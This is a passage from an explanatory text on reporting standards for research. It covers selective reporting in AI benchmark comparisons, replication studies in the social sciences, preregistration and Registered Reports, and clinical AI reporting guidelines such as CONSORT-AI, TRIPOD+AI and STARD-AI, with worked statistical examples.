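The same freedom exists when a developer tests a general-purpose model. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on ten independent benchmarks, and the two are in fact equally good. At the 5% level, each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

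as the chance of at least one false difference. Some of these will favour the old model, but the developer needn't mention them. The chance of at least one false win for the new model is 1 − 0.975^10, about 22%.

Chance also produces sizable gains. If the models are equally good and each difference in scores has a standard error of 1.5 points, the developer can still expect its best result on ten independent benchmarks to show a gain of about 2.3 points. This is because the largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean (1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3). A gain of that size wouldn't be statistically significant even on a single benchmark, where the threshold is about 2.9 points, but a reader can't tell this from a bar chart without standard errors.

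A reader who knows there were ten comparisons can correct for them. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance of a false difference near 5%, and raises the difference required on any single benchmark from 2.9 points to about 4.2. If the developer shows only the best three results, the reader doesn't know how large a correction to make.

The benchmark is only one of the choices that play the part of outcomes. Others are:

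- **The metric.** A developer can count only fully solved tasks or give partial credit.
- **The number of attempts.** A model that gets ten tries at each problem, with credit if any of them works, will score higher than one that gets a single try.
- **The prompt.** Small changes in the wording of the instructions can move a score, and a developer may try many wordings for its own model and one for the rival.
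- **The checkpoint.** This is a saved copy of the model from one stage of training. Reporting the copy that happened to score best is like reporting the week in which the patients happened to feel best.

There's nothing wrong with trying many prompts or checkpoints and keeping the best one, but it is an error to report the score used to select it as if it were a fresh measurement. A developer can avoid this by selecting on one set of tasks and reporting the result on another, or by specifying the benchmark, metric, number of attempts, prompt and checkpoint in advance and labelling everything else as exploratory.

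Advance registration is harder to verify in AI evaluation than in medicine. A trial has a date on which the first patient enrolled, but a developer can run a public benchmark in an afternoon and register the plan after seeing the score. Social scientists who work with existing data have the same problem. One of their answers is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews and provisionally accepts a study before the results exist.

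## Reporting standards in the social sciences after the replication crisis

Social scientists adopted registration later than medical researchers did, and mostly because well-known findings had failed to replicate. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were about half as large.

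In April 2026 *Nature* published three larger projects, which drew on papers from 2009 to 2018 in fields from economics to education. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested 274 published claims on data that the original authors had not used. A claim replicated if the new result was significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The replication rate was 49% when each of the 164 papers counted once and 55% when each claim did. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, or from about 6% of the variation explained to about 1%. Across thirteen definitions of success, the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

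A commentary, *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, objects that nobody can call such a rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. That is a fair objection to the number on its own, because the replication team tested only positive results and chance will have inflated some of those, so even in a sound literature not every result would replicate. But the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so when one fails, probably either the original effect was overstated or the new study differed in a way that mattered.

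Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, used a much easier test, checking whether the same analysis of the same data gives the published numbers. They could get the authors' data for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers they assessed, 53.6% reproduced exactly and 73.5% at least approximately. About 75% reproduced exactly when the authors had supplied both data and code, compared with about 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from its sources and write new code.

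### One dataset, many defensible analyses

Suppose a psychologist has survey data on teenagers' phone use and sleep. She must decide whether to include weekends, drop teenagers who report implausibly long phone use, measure sleep in hours or by self-rated quality, adjust for family income, and treat phone use as a number or as two categories, heavy and light. Each choice has two reasonable answers, which makes 2^5 = 32 possible analyses. By the same arithmetic as for the ten benchmarks, 32 independent analyses would give at least one significant result about 81% of the time even if phones had no effect. These analyses all use the same teenagers, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

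The psychologist can let the results guide her choice among the 32 analyses without running them all. She may run one, find no effect, look at the data again and decide, sensibly, that she should have dropped the implausible answers. If the first analysis had found an effect, she would have stopped there. Her paper will describe a single analysis, and each step in it will be defensible.

Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, measured how much conclusions depend on analysts' choices. They took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts, who tested the claim in whatever way they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the analysts reached the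 original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Claims from experiments were more robust than claims from observational data, where analysts usually have more choices to make.

The new estimates also tended to be smaller than the published ones. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, but Aczel and colleagues point out that the reanalysts may instead have favoured analyses that gave small ones. The reanalysts had seen the original papers, which could have made them more likely to choose a similar analysis or tempted some of them to choose a different one.

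### The American Psychological Association's standards

The American Psychological Association published its Journal Article Reporting Standards in 2008, before the crisis, and a group led by the psychologist Mark Appelbaum revised them in 2018. The standards for experiments are based heavily on CONSORT and include its flow diagram. Authors must explain how they chose the sample size, whom they excluded and why, and which hypotheses and analyses they had planned. They must also list every measure they collected, including those that don't appear in the results.

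That last requirement would make the psychologist disclose her second measure of sleep, but not the order in which she made her decisions. If she misremembers her third analysis as the one she had planned, she can still comply fully with the standards, and readers have no document to check her memory against.

### The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines

The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines are a menu of policies from which journals, funders and universities can choose. More than 5,000 journals and organisations have signed up in support since 2015. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which covers seven practices: registering the study, sharing the protocol, sharing the analysis plan, using a reporting guideline, and making the materials, data and code available.

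An organisation can ask for each practice at one of three levels. Under "disclosed", researchers only have to state whether they did it, so a psychologist who did not register her study complies by saying so. Under "shared and cited", she must register the study and cite the registration. Under "certified", someone independent must also confirm that the registration was complete and made at the right time. Certification is the most useful level for readers but takes the most work, so a journal may reasonably require it only for randomised trials.

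The 2025 version also describes two checks on the results. An outsider can rerun the analysis on the same data, or compare the paper with the registration and plans to see whether the authors reported results selectively, much as the COMPare team did for medical trials. TOP lists four kinds of study that help to verify findings: replications, Registered Reports, projects like that of Aczel and colleagues, and "multiverse" studies, in which one team runs all the reasonable analyses and shows the full range of results. A multiverse study of the phone survey would report all 32 results.

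Grant and colleagues dropped the word "preregistration" because it had come to cover registrations, protocols and analysis plans alike, and because "pre-" does not specify before which event. The relevant event in a trial is the first enrolment, but in a study of existing data it is when the researchers get access to the data.

Evidence that such policies work is mostly observational. Miske and colleagues found higher reproducibility in journals that require data sharing, but this comparison has the same weakness as comparing journals that endorse CONSORT with those that don't.

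### Registered Reports

With a Registered Report, the journal decides whether to publish a study before the research is done. Authors first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If reviewers approve, sometimes after asking for changes to the design, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The authors then run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not reconsider whether the study was worth doing. Authors can add unplanned analyses if they label them as such. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, counted 295 journals that offered the format.

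*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The promise of publication may not account for the whole gap. Chambers and Tzavella note that authors who know a null result will be published can test riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract people who were already careful about bias. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the Registered Reports. Matching makes the papers more alike, but it can't remove differences in how risky the hypotheses were or how careful the authors were, and O'Mahony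 does not settle what caused the gap.

The selection objection is a good reason not to treat 44% as the success rate psychology would have without bias, but it does much less to explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% would succeed. Some failures must have gone unpublished or been turned into successes during analysis, unless psychologists were nearly always right and ran much larger studies than they are known for.

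Preregistration without the promise of publication seems to have less effect than a Registered Report. Among 193 preregistered psychology studies and 193 similar studies without preregistration, the average share of positive results was almost the same (69% and 68%), though the preregistered studies had larger samples. Researchers chose whether to register, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others, but it suggests that much of the benefit of a Registered Report comes from the early review and guaranteed publication.

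### REFORMS and data leakage

Data leakage can also produce machine learning results that don't hold up. Researchers usually train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest to estimate how well it will predict new cases. Leakage occurs when the model benefits from information it would not have in real use, often because the training and test data overlap. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. Several papers on predicting civil wars had claimed that complex models clearly beat older statistical methods, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

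*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 32 items in eight modules, written by researchers from computer science, the social sciences, medicine and other fields. Researchers using it first state the goals of their study, including the population their claim covers and their reason for using machine learning. They then report what others need to rerun the work, the quality of the data and how they cleaned it, how they built and chose their models, how they prevented leakage, how they measured performance and its uncertainty, and where they expect the findings to hold. Under the modelling items, they report all the models they trained, not just the best one, which addresses part of the problem of flexible analysis.

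Suppose researchers build a model to warn schools early about pupils who are likely to drop out. They have three yearly records for each of 1,000 pupils, and they put a random fifth of the 3,000 records in the test set. Under one leakage item, researchers report how they dealt with duplicates and dependencies between the training and test data. These researchers didn't deal with them. For about 96% of the test records (1 − 0.2²), the training data contain another record of the same pupil, along with whether that pupil dropped out. The model can score well by recognising pupils, which will be useless at a new school. The researchers should have kept all of each pupil's records in the same set.

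Under another item, authors justify why each input is legitimate for the task. Suppose a model that predicts dropout uses the number of days a pupil was absent over the whole school year. A pupil who leaves in February is absent every day after that, so the model is partly detecting dropouts after the fact. A teacher who consults it in October also won't have that number. This problem would be easy to miss in a long table of inputs, but authors have to consider each input separately to complete the item.

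Language models have a similar problem when benchmark questions end up in their training data. Balloccu and colleagues audited 255 studies of ChatGPT and found that together they had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year (cited in Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*). Outside evaluators usually can't answer the REFORMS item on duplicates for such models because they can't see the training data.

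### Preregistering AI evaluations

Several groups have proposed preregistration for AI research. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drafted questions that language technology researchers could answer before a study, and argued for Registered Reports. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) offered a short template in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, partly to stop researchers from reusing test data without noticing. For experiments on people who use AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts one of its five principles from the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines and warns about hidden choices of model, prompt and data cleaning.

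Actual examples are less common. Reviewers for a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, judged proposals before the authors had results. More recently, *Frontier Lag* audited papers that test language models. Gringras and Salahshoor registered numbered hypotheses for the audit and report that the data supported two of the confirmatory ones but not a third. Without registration, the third might have gone unreported. However, they say only that they registered the study before posting the paper online, which does not establish that they did so before seeing the data. This ambiguity led Grant and colleagues to drop the term "preregistration".

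The natural deadline for registering a plan to test a new model is the evaluator's first access to it. Outsiders can show they met this deadline by registering before the model's public release. A developer has access from the start, so its registration proves much less unless someone independent can inspect the records of its test runs.

The main objection to fixing an evaluation plan in advance is that nobody can plan the most valuable tests of a new model. Evaluators often don't know what the model can do until they have used it for a while. They change the prompts, give it other tools, and follow up on unexpected behaviour. If they had to stick to the plan, they might miss a dangerous ability that it didn't cover.

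As in a Registered Report, evaluators can fix a few tests in advance and still explore as much as they like, as long as they label the exploration as such. If they can show that a model broke into a secured test computer once, it has that ability, whether or not they planned the test. The label matters more for a claim that the model succeeds 40% of the time, or more often than its predecessor, because the evaluators could have picked the tasks or prompts that gave that result.

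A plan matters most for claims that a model *cannot* do something, because an evaluator who hopes for a low score can stop trying. The plan can set a minimum amount of effort, such as the number of expert hours and attempts and the tools available to the model, even though it can't list every prompt in advance.

Full Registered Reports would be harder to arrange. Reviewing a plan takes time, and Gringras and Salahshoor note that leading developers release new models every few weeks or months. A plan that names one model may be out of date before reviewers approve it. Evaluators could instead get approval for a rule, such as testing the strongest model publicly available on the day the study begins.

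## CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI: clinical trials of AI systems

Models that change between the plan and the test also cause problems in clinical trials. A drug has a fixed formula, so a report that gives its name, dose and schedule contains most of what other doctors need to repeat the treatment. An AI system that reads scans may change with every software update. It may fail on a blurred scan, or on one from another manufacturer's machine. It usually affects the patient only through a doctor, who can ignore it. The 2010 version of CONSORT called for enough detail about a treatment for others to replicate it, but did not mention any of these issues.

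In September 2020 an international group extended the CONSORT and SPIRIT guidelines to cover trials of AI systems. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera et al., 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the checklist for trial reports. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu et al., 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the checklist for protocols. Separate guidelines cover studies that only develop a model or measure its accuracy.

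### Guidelines written ahead of the trials

In May 2019 the group searched ClinicalTrials.gov and found 316 registered trials of AI systems, of which 62 were complete and only seven had published results. Two of those seven reports referred to CONSORT. The group drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, an earlier review of image-reading systems and the advice of outside experts.

It then invited 169 people, including doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, regulators and patients, to rate the items in a Delphi process. The first round drew 103 responses and the second 91, and participants proposed 12 more items. In January 2020, 31 of them met in Birmingham for two days to discuss and vote on the items, each of which needed 80% of the votes to be included. Another 34 people then tested a draft of the checklists.

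The item requiring authors to say how they handled poor-quality or missing input data nearly failed, with only 77% of the vote for CONSORT-AI and 73% for SPIRIT-AI. The experts reworded it and voted again, and 97% approved.

Liu and colleagues debated whether to cover systems that keep learning from new data while in use, but left them out because healthcare had no real examples yet. They acknowledge that they often had no completed trials to guide them. Most medical AI at the time detected disease, made diagnoses or sorted patients by urgency, and they think this probably influenced which items they chose.

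### What the 14 items let a reader check

Three of the items concern intended use. Authors must say in the title or abstract that the treatment involves AI and what it is for. They must also explain who uses it and at what point in a patient's care. The same software could replace a radiologist's reading, support it, or settle a disagreement between two radiologists. With these details, a hospital can check whether the trial tested the use it has in mind.

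Four items cover the patients and the data. Besides the usual entry criteria for patients, authors give criteria for the input data, explain how they obtained and selected it, and say what they did when it was poor or missing. A patient who meets the entry criteria may still produce a scan that the software cannot use. If investigators drop such cases without reporting them, the system looks better than it is. Suppose software detects 90% of cases of diabetic eye disease in readable photographs, but 15% of photographs are unreadable. If the disease is equally common among patients with readable and unreadable photographs, and nobody follows up the unreadable ones, the software detects only about 77% of all cases (0.85 × 0.90).

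It also matters when investigators reject a scan. Rejecting it before randomisation is a choice about who enters the trial, while rejecting it afterwards removes a patient from the analysis, and the flow diagram must show that removal.

Two more items cover the system's version and its setup at each site. Authors state which version they used, whether the earlier studies that justified the trial used the same one, and whether it changed during the trial. They also describe the equipment each site needed and any retraining of the model on local data. Readers can then tell whether the product now on sale is the one tested, and whether every hospital in the trial used the same system.

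One item covers who handles the inputs and what expertise they need. For example, a pathologist may choose which part of a tissue slide the software examines. If the software misses a tumour, readers can't tell a user's mistake from a software error unless they know which part the pathologist was supposed to choose.

One item requires authors to specify the AI system's output, which may be a diagnosis, a probability, an alarm or a change in the rate of a drug infusion. Another requires them to explain what clinicians did with it. In Liu and colleagues' example, a system gives the probability that a mark on the skin is cancer, and the report gives the threshold for removing the mark, such as 80%. Authors must also report where clinicians departed from the protocol. When a trial finds no benefit, this information helps to show whether the software was wrong or the doctors disregarded it.

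The experts' worries about safety led to the item on error analysis. Imperceptible changes to an image can reverse a system's diagnosis, and a fault in widely used software could harm patients in many hospitals at once. The item requires authors to report the results of any analysis of the system's errors and how they identified the errors. The analysis is optional, but authors who don't do one must explain why.

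The last item requires authors to state whether and how others can obtain the system or its code. Authors can comply by saying that both are secret, which at least lets readers know that nobody outside the company can test the system.

### What SPIRIT-AI adds

Fourteen of SPIRIT-AI's 15 items correspond to items in CONSORT-AI. The other requires investigators to describe the existing evidence for the system, published or not, and to consider whether that evidence comes from a similar use, setting and group of patients. An ethics committee can use this information to judge whether software developed at one hospital is ready for a trial at another.

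The other 14 are useful at this stage because they put choices on record before the results exist. If the protocol names version 2.1 and the report names version 2.3, a reader can see that something changed, just as a reader can detect a switched outcome from a registry entry. Advance planning may matter most for error analysis. Both extensions let investigators define what counts as an error, and investigators who wait until they have seen the failures can choose a definition that excludes those that reflect badly on the system.

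### The items applied to colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and removes any polyps, some of which could become cancer. Several companies sell software that analyzes the video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. Trials usually compare adenoma detection rates, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one pathologist-confirmed adenoma (a precancerous polyp).

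Suppose the rate is 30% with the software and 22% without it, and the report says only that doctors "were assisted by AI". The CONSORT-AI items would bring out several facts that affect what the 8 points mean:

- **Inputs.** The software may have watched the whole procedure live, or only clips that the doctor selected. In the second case the doctor had probably already noticed something. The report should also say what happened when the bowel was too poorly cleaned for a clear view.
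- **Users.** Beginners may gain more from the software than specialists, so a result from one group may not apply to the other.
- **Output.** The doctors may have had to examine every marked spot, or been free to ignore the marks. If they had to stop at each one, some of the gain could come from looking more slowly.
- **Errors.** The detection rate does not count false alarms, which prolong the procedure and may lead doctors to remove harmless tissue. Nor does it count further adenomas that the software missed in a patient who already had one.
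- **Version and access.** Another hospital needs both to know whether it can buy or test the same system.

The item on poor-quality data fits this case badly because some systems automatically skip images they cannot process. Investigators may then think they have nothing to report, but a doctor would want to know how much of the procedure the software skipped.

### The audit of 65 trials

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on how closely authors follow CONSORT-AI in practice. It covers 65 trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared, excluding any submitted before then. Ten of the trials tested software for colonoscopy. Martindale and colleagues checked each report against 51 items, the 14 new ones and 37 from CONSORT 2010. The median report satisfied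 90% of them.

Only 20% of the reports satisfied the item on the version of the algorithm, 42% satisfied the one on access to the system or its code, and 31% gave the location of the full protocol. Every report specified the system's output and intended use, which would be hard to leave out of any paper about the system.

These gaps don't show in the median because all 51 items count equally. A report that omitted only the version, access, the protocol, the handling of poor-quality data and the error analysis would score 46 out of 51 (90%). Its readers would not know which system the trial tested, whether they could test it themselves, what the investigators had planned or how the system fails. The median for the 14 AI items alone was 86% (12 of 14), and authors most often left out the version and access items.

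The scoring was also somewhat lenient. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as satisfied if it did not apply, and did not require abstracts to name the type of model. Liu, who led the work on CONSORT-AI, was one of the two scorers of the AI items. This probably helped the scorers interpret the items as intended, but it also means that the guideline's developers were assessing its success.

The missing version number is the most serious of these gaps. Companies bring AI devices to market based on trials published years earlier, and without a version number nobody can tell how much the product has changed since. If two trials of a system report different results, they may have tested different versions.

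Few authors seem to have used CONSORT-AI. Only 10 of the 65 reports cited it. Of the 52 journals that published the reports, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required CONSORT 2010. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI had a median score of 96%, compared with 84% for those that cited no guideline. As with journal endorsement of CONSORT, the guideline may not have caused the difference.

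### Later audits

*Concordance with CONSORT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomised controlled trials* covers 57 trials of AI systems in cancer, which reported a median of 82% of the items across both checklists. The median for the AI items was 93% both before and after the publication of CONSORT-AI, so the audit gives no sign that the guideline improved reporting, though only eight of the trials came before it. Trials at serious risk of bias reported 57% of items, compared with 84% for those at low risk. Some of that gap may arise because assessors rate a trial as risky when its report leaves out information they need.

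*Concordance with SPIRIT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomized controlled trial protocols* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) found only 12 oncology protocols. Eight named the algorithm version, but only six met the item on planned error analysis and five met the item on access. Investigators who publish a protocol are probably more careful than average, so these figures may overstate how well protocols are typically reported.

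*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) assessed 19 trial reports on the AI items alone and found that they adequately reported 65% of those items. The most recent audit, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), covers 74 reports of trials of generative AI for medical purposes. All but one of these trials tested systems based on language models. The table compares three of the audits on six of the 14 items.

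| Share of reports that satisfied the item | 65 AI trials, 2020–2022 | 19 primary-care trials | 74 generative-AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for input data | 74% | 26% | 4% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Handling of poor-quality data | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| How the output affected care | 100% | 74% | 51% |
| Error analysis | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Access to the system or code | 42% | 16% | 42% |

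The differences between columns reflect the scoring as much as the trials. Ko and colleagues broke each item into separate questions and gave credit only if a report answered all that applied, so a report that named an exact version but did not say whether it had changed during the trial got no credit. When they gave partial credit instead, most of the pattern remained, and the average for poor-quality data, the item that nearly failed the vote in 2020, rose only from 0% to 5%.

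Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. They satisfied 64% of applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest, but the difference was statistically significant for only two items, access and the handling of inputs by users. Citing the guideline made no detectable difference to whether authors fully reported the AI system's version.

### Old checklists and new systems

CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI extend checklists that CONSORT 2025 and SPIRIT 2025 have replaced. Hopewell and colleagues write that CONSORT 2010 "should no longer be used". The item numbers no longer match, which is easy to fix, but some content also needs to move. CONSORT-AI puts access to the code under funding because the 2010 checklist had no item on sharing materials, whereas the 2025 version does. The new item on how investigators actually delivered the treatment also overlaps with CONSORT-AI's item on how clinicians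 used the AI system's output. Hopewell and colleagues plan to align the extensions with the 2025 checklists and advise authors to use the existing versions until then. As of December 2026, the developers do not appear to have announced a revision of either extension.

Renumbering won't solve the problems with chatbots. The 2020 guidelines were written for a system that stays fixed during a trial and receives data such as scans or laboratory results. Half of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed used off-the-shelf commercial products, which vendors can update at any time without a public record. Several models that perform differently have been called "GPT-4", so authors can give a version and still leave readers unsure which model they used.

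Even an exact version may not be enough, because a chatbot's answers also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions given before the user's first message. Only 20 of the 74 reports included one. The company's own website may also add hidden instructions or a search tool that are absent when researchers connect to the model directly. Settings can affect the answers too. In one simulation that Ko and colleagues cite, GPT-4o repeatedly diagnosed four emergency cases, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 89% as the researchers turned up the setting that controls randomness. CONSORT-AI doesn't list the prompt or the settings among the items to report, though some newer guidelines for language models do.

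Poor-quality input is also harder to define for typed messages than for scans. Software can reject a scan below a certain resolution, but a patient can write a readable message and forget to mention chest pain. Ko and colleagues suggest that investigators report whether users typed freely or followed a template, and what kinds of message the system should not receive, such as those containing identifiable patient data.

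Error analysis may be the hardest item to adapt. A pathologist can confirm whether a marked polyp was an adenoma, but there is no such test for a session of AI-delivered counselling. Martindale and colleagues found that trials of such programs rarely analysed errors. They also had trouble deciding what would count as an error, apart from obvious nonsense. They suggest reporting harmful effects instead, though these may also be hard to detect. Investigators could at least use the protocol to list the failures they will look for, such as advice that delays urgent care, and have clinicians read a random sample of the conversations.

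## TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and DECIDE-AI: prediction, diagnosis and first clinical use

CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, which come late in the development of a clinical AI tool. Developers usually start by training a model on stored records and testing its predictions. They then measure how accurately it detects a disease, and a few clinicians try it on real patients before anyone plans a large trial. Separate guidelines cover the reports of these earlier studies.

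Suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its data scientists train a model on past patients' records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis within 48 hours, and they follow TRIPOD+AI when they report this work. The team then sets the software to sound an alarm above a certain level of risk and compares the alarms with specialists' diagnoses. This is a study of diagnostic accuracy, so the team follows STARD-AI in reporting it. Finally, nurses on two wards start using the alarm, and the team follows DECIDE-AI in reporting the first two months.

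### Building the risk model

TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) first appeared in 2015, when most developers of clinical prediction models used regression. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaces the 2015 version and covers both regression and machine learning. It has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems. In the Delphi process, 170 people responded in the first round and 200 in the second. An item on involving patients and the public received 69% support, just under the 70% threshold, but the steering group kept it for discussion and it is now item 19.

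Authors must describe where the data used to build and test the model came from, and point out any differences between the two sets. If the sepsis team trained its model on intensive-care patients, a reader who works on a general ward should know that. Authors must also justify the sample size. A dataset of 20,000 patients may still be too small, because if only 1% of them developed sepsis, the model had just 200 cases to learn from.

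Missing data can badly distort a sepsis model. Doctors tend to order a blood test for lactate, a sign of severe infection, when they already suspect that something is wrong. If researchers drop every patient without a lactate result, the remaining patients will be sicker than those on the wards as a whole. Authors must say how they handled missing values and why they left any data out. They must also explain what a user should do when an input is missing in practice, since missing inputs will be common if the model needs lactate.

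Questions about fairness appear throughout the checklist. Suppose doctors test for sepsis less often in patients who don't speak the local language. The records will then show too few cases in this group, and a model trained on them will underestimate the group's risk. Testing the model on other records from the same hospital won't expose the problem, because those records have the same gap. Authors must therefore state whether they identified the outcome in the same way across social groups. They must also report the model's performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals.

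The checklist has separate items for the analysis code and the model itself. Authors say whether others can obtain the analysis code, and give enough detail about the model (a formula, code or an online interface) for others to calculate predictions for new patients. Another hospital needs the model details to test the model on its own patients.

Like CONSORT, TRIPOD+AI is not a quality score. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI instead to judge risk of bias. Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models, which now have their own extension, TRIPOD-LLM.

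### Good ranking and wrong risks

Authors must specify how they measured the model's performance and why they chose those measures. Two of the main measures are discrimination and calibration, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Discrimination is how well the model's estimates separate patients who develop the condition from those who don't. The usual measure is the c statistic, also called the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

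Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match the observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk of sepsis will develop it.

Suppose the team tests its model on 1,000 patients and gets these results:

| Estimated risk | Patients | Cases the model predicts | Actual cases | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 15 | 10% |
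| 2% | 800 | 16 | 8 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 86 | 43 | 4.3% |

The model ranks patients well, with a c statistic of about 0.85, but every estimate is twice as high as it should be. If the hospital gives antibiotics to everyone with an estimated risk above 15%, it will treat the 150 patients in the middle group, whose actual risk is only 10%.

Halving every estimate would correct the calibration completely but would not change the c statistic, which depends only on how the estimates rank the patients. Readers therefore can't detect this error in a paper that reports only the c statistic. A calibration plot, with estimated risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis, would show the error, because all three points would lie below the diagonal.

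An error like this can arise when sepsis was twice as common among the patients in the training data. It can also arise because developers sometimes duplicate the rare sepsis cases to give the model more examples, and the model then learns that sepsis is more common than it is. TRIPOD+AI requires authors who use such a method to say why and how they used it, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

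### From a risk estimate to an alarm

A diagnostic accuracy study compares an index test, here the alarm, with a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. Because no single laboratory test settles whether a patient has sepsis, the hospital asks specialists to review each patient's full record. Readers need to know how they did this. If the specialists could see whether the alarm had sounded, they may have leaned towards agreeing with it. If the team excluded patients on whom the specialists disagreed, it tested the alarm only on the easier cases.

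Suppose the team tests the alarm on 10,000 ward patients, of whom 1% have sepsis:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test correctly clears, here 8,910 out of 9,900, also 90%. A nurse who hears the alarm needs the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, which is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. Eleven of every 12 alarms are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces 990 false alarms. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alarm who don't have sepsis, is 99.9%, though it would be 99% if the alarm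 never sounded.

The predictive value depends on how common the disease is. In an intensive-care unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right 69% of the time. In a test set the team had assembled from equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, it would be right 90% of the time. A ward manager who saw only the 90% figure would expect too many of the alarms to be right. Sensitivity and specificity may themselves change in another hospital, where patients are different and staff take measurements at different times, so testing on outside data is also valuable.

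The alarm's performance also depends on its threshold. If the team raises it, sensitivity might fall to 70% and specificity rise to 98%. The alarm would then sound 268 times instead of 1,080, and 26% of the alarms would be correct, but it would miss 30 patients with sepsis instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. But a team that tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best one will overstate the alarm's performance, for the same reason as a developer who reports the best of many prompts. TRIPOD+AI asks developers to explain how they chose any threshold.

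The general guideline for accuracy studies, STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), has 30 items in its 2015 version. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) argued that STARD did not deal with several problems specific to AI. Authors often left unclear how they had prepared the data, how they had developed the model and whether they had tested it on outside data. They also used "validation" in different senses. Machine-learning researchers may mean tuning a model's settings, while medical researchers usually mean testing the finished model. A reader who confuses the two may take a score from the tuning data as evidence that the model works on new patients.

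Sounderajah and colleagues planned to build STARD-AI on the 2015 checklist. They surveyed 80 experts for ideas and set a 75% threshold for agreement in the Delphi rounds. The proposed topics included data preparation, the split between training and test data, the use of outside datasets, fairness, unfamiliar performance measures and how people interact with the system. For the sepsis alarm, readers of a report covering these topics would learn where the 10,000 records came from, whether any of the same patients were in the training data, and whether the team had tried the alarm at a second hospital. The guideline came out in September 2025, and the EQUATOR Network lists it as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

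### The first two months on the wards

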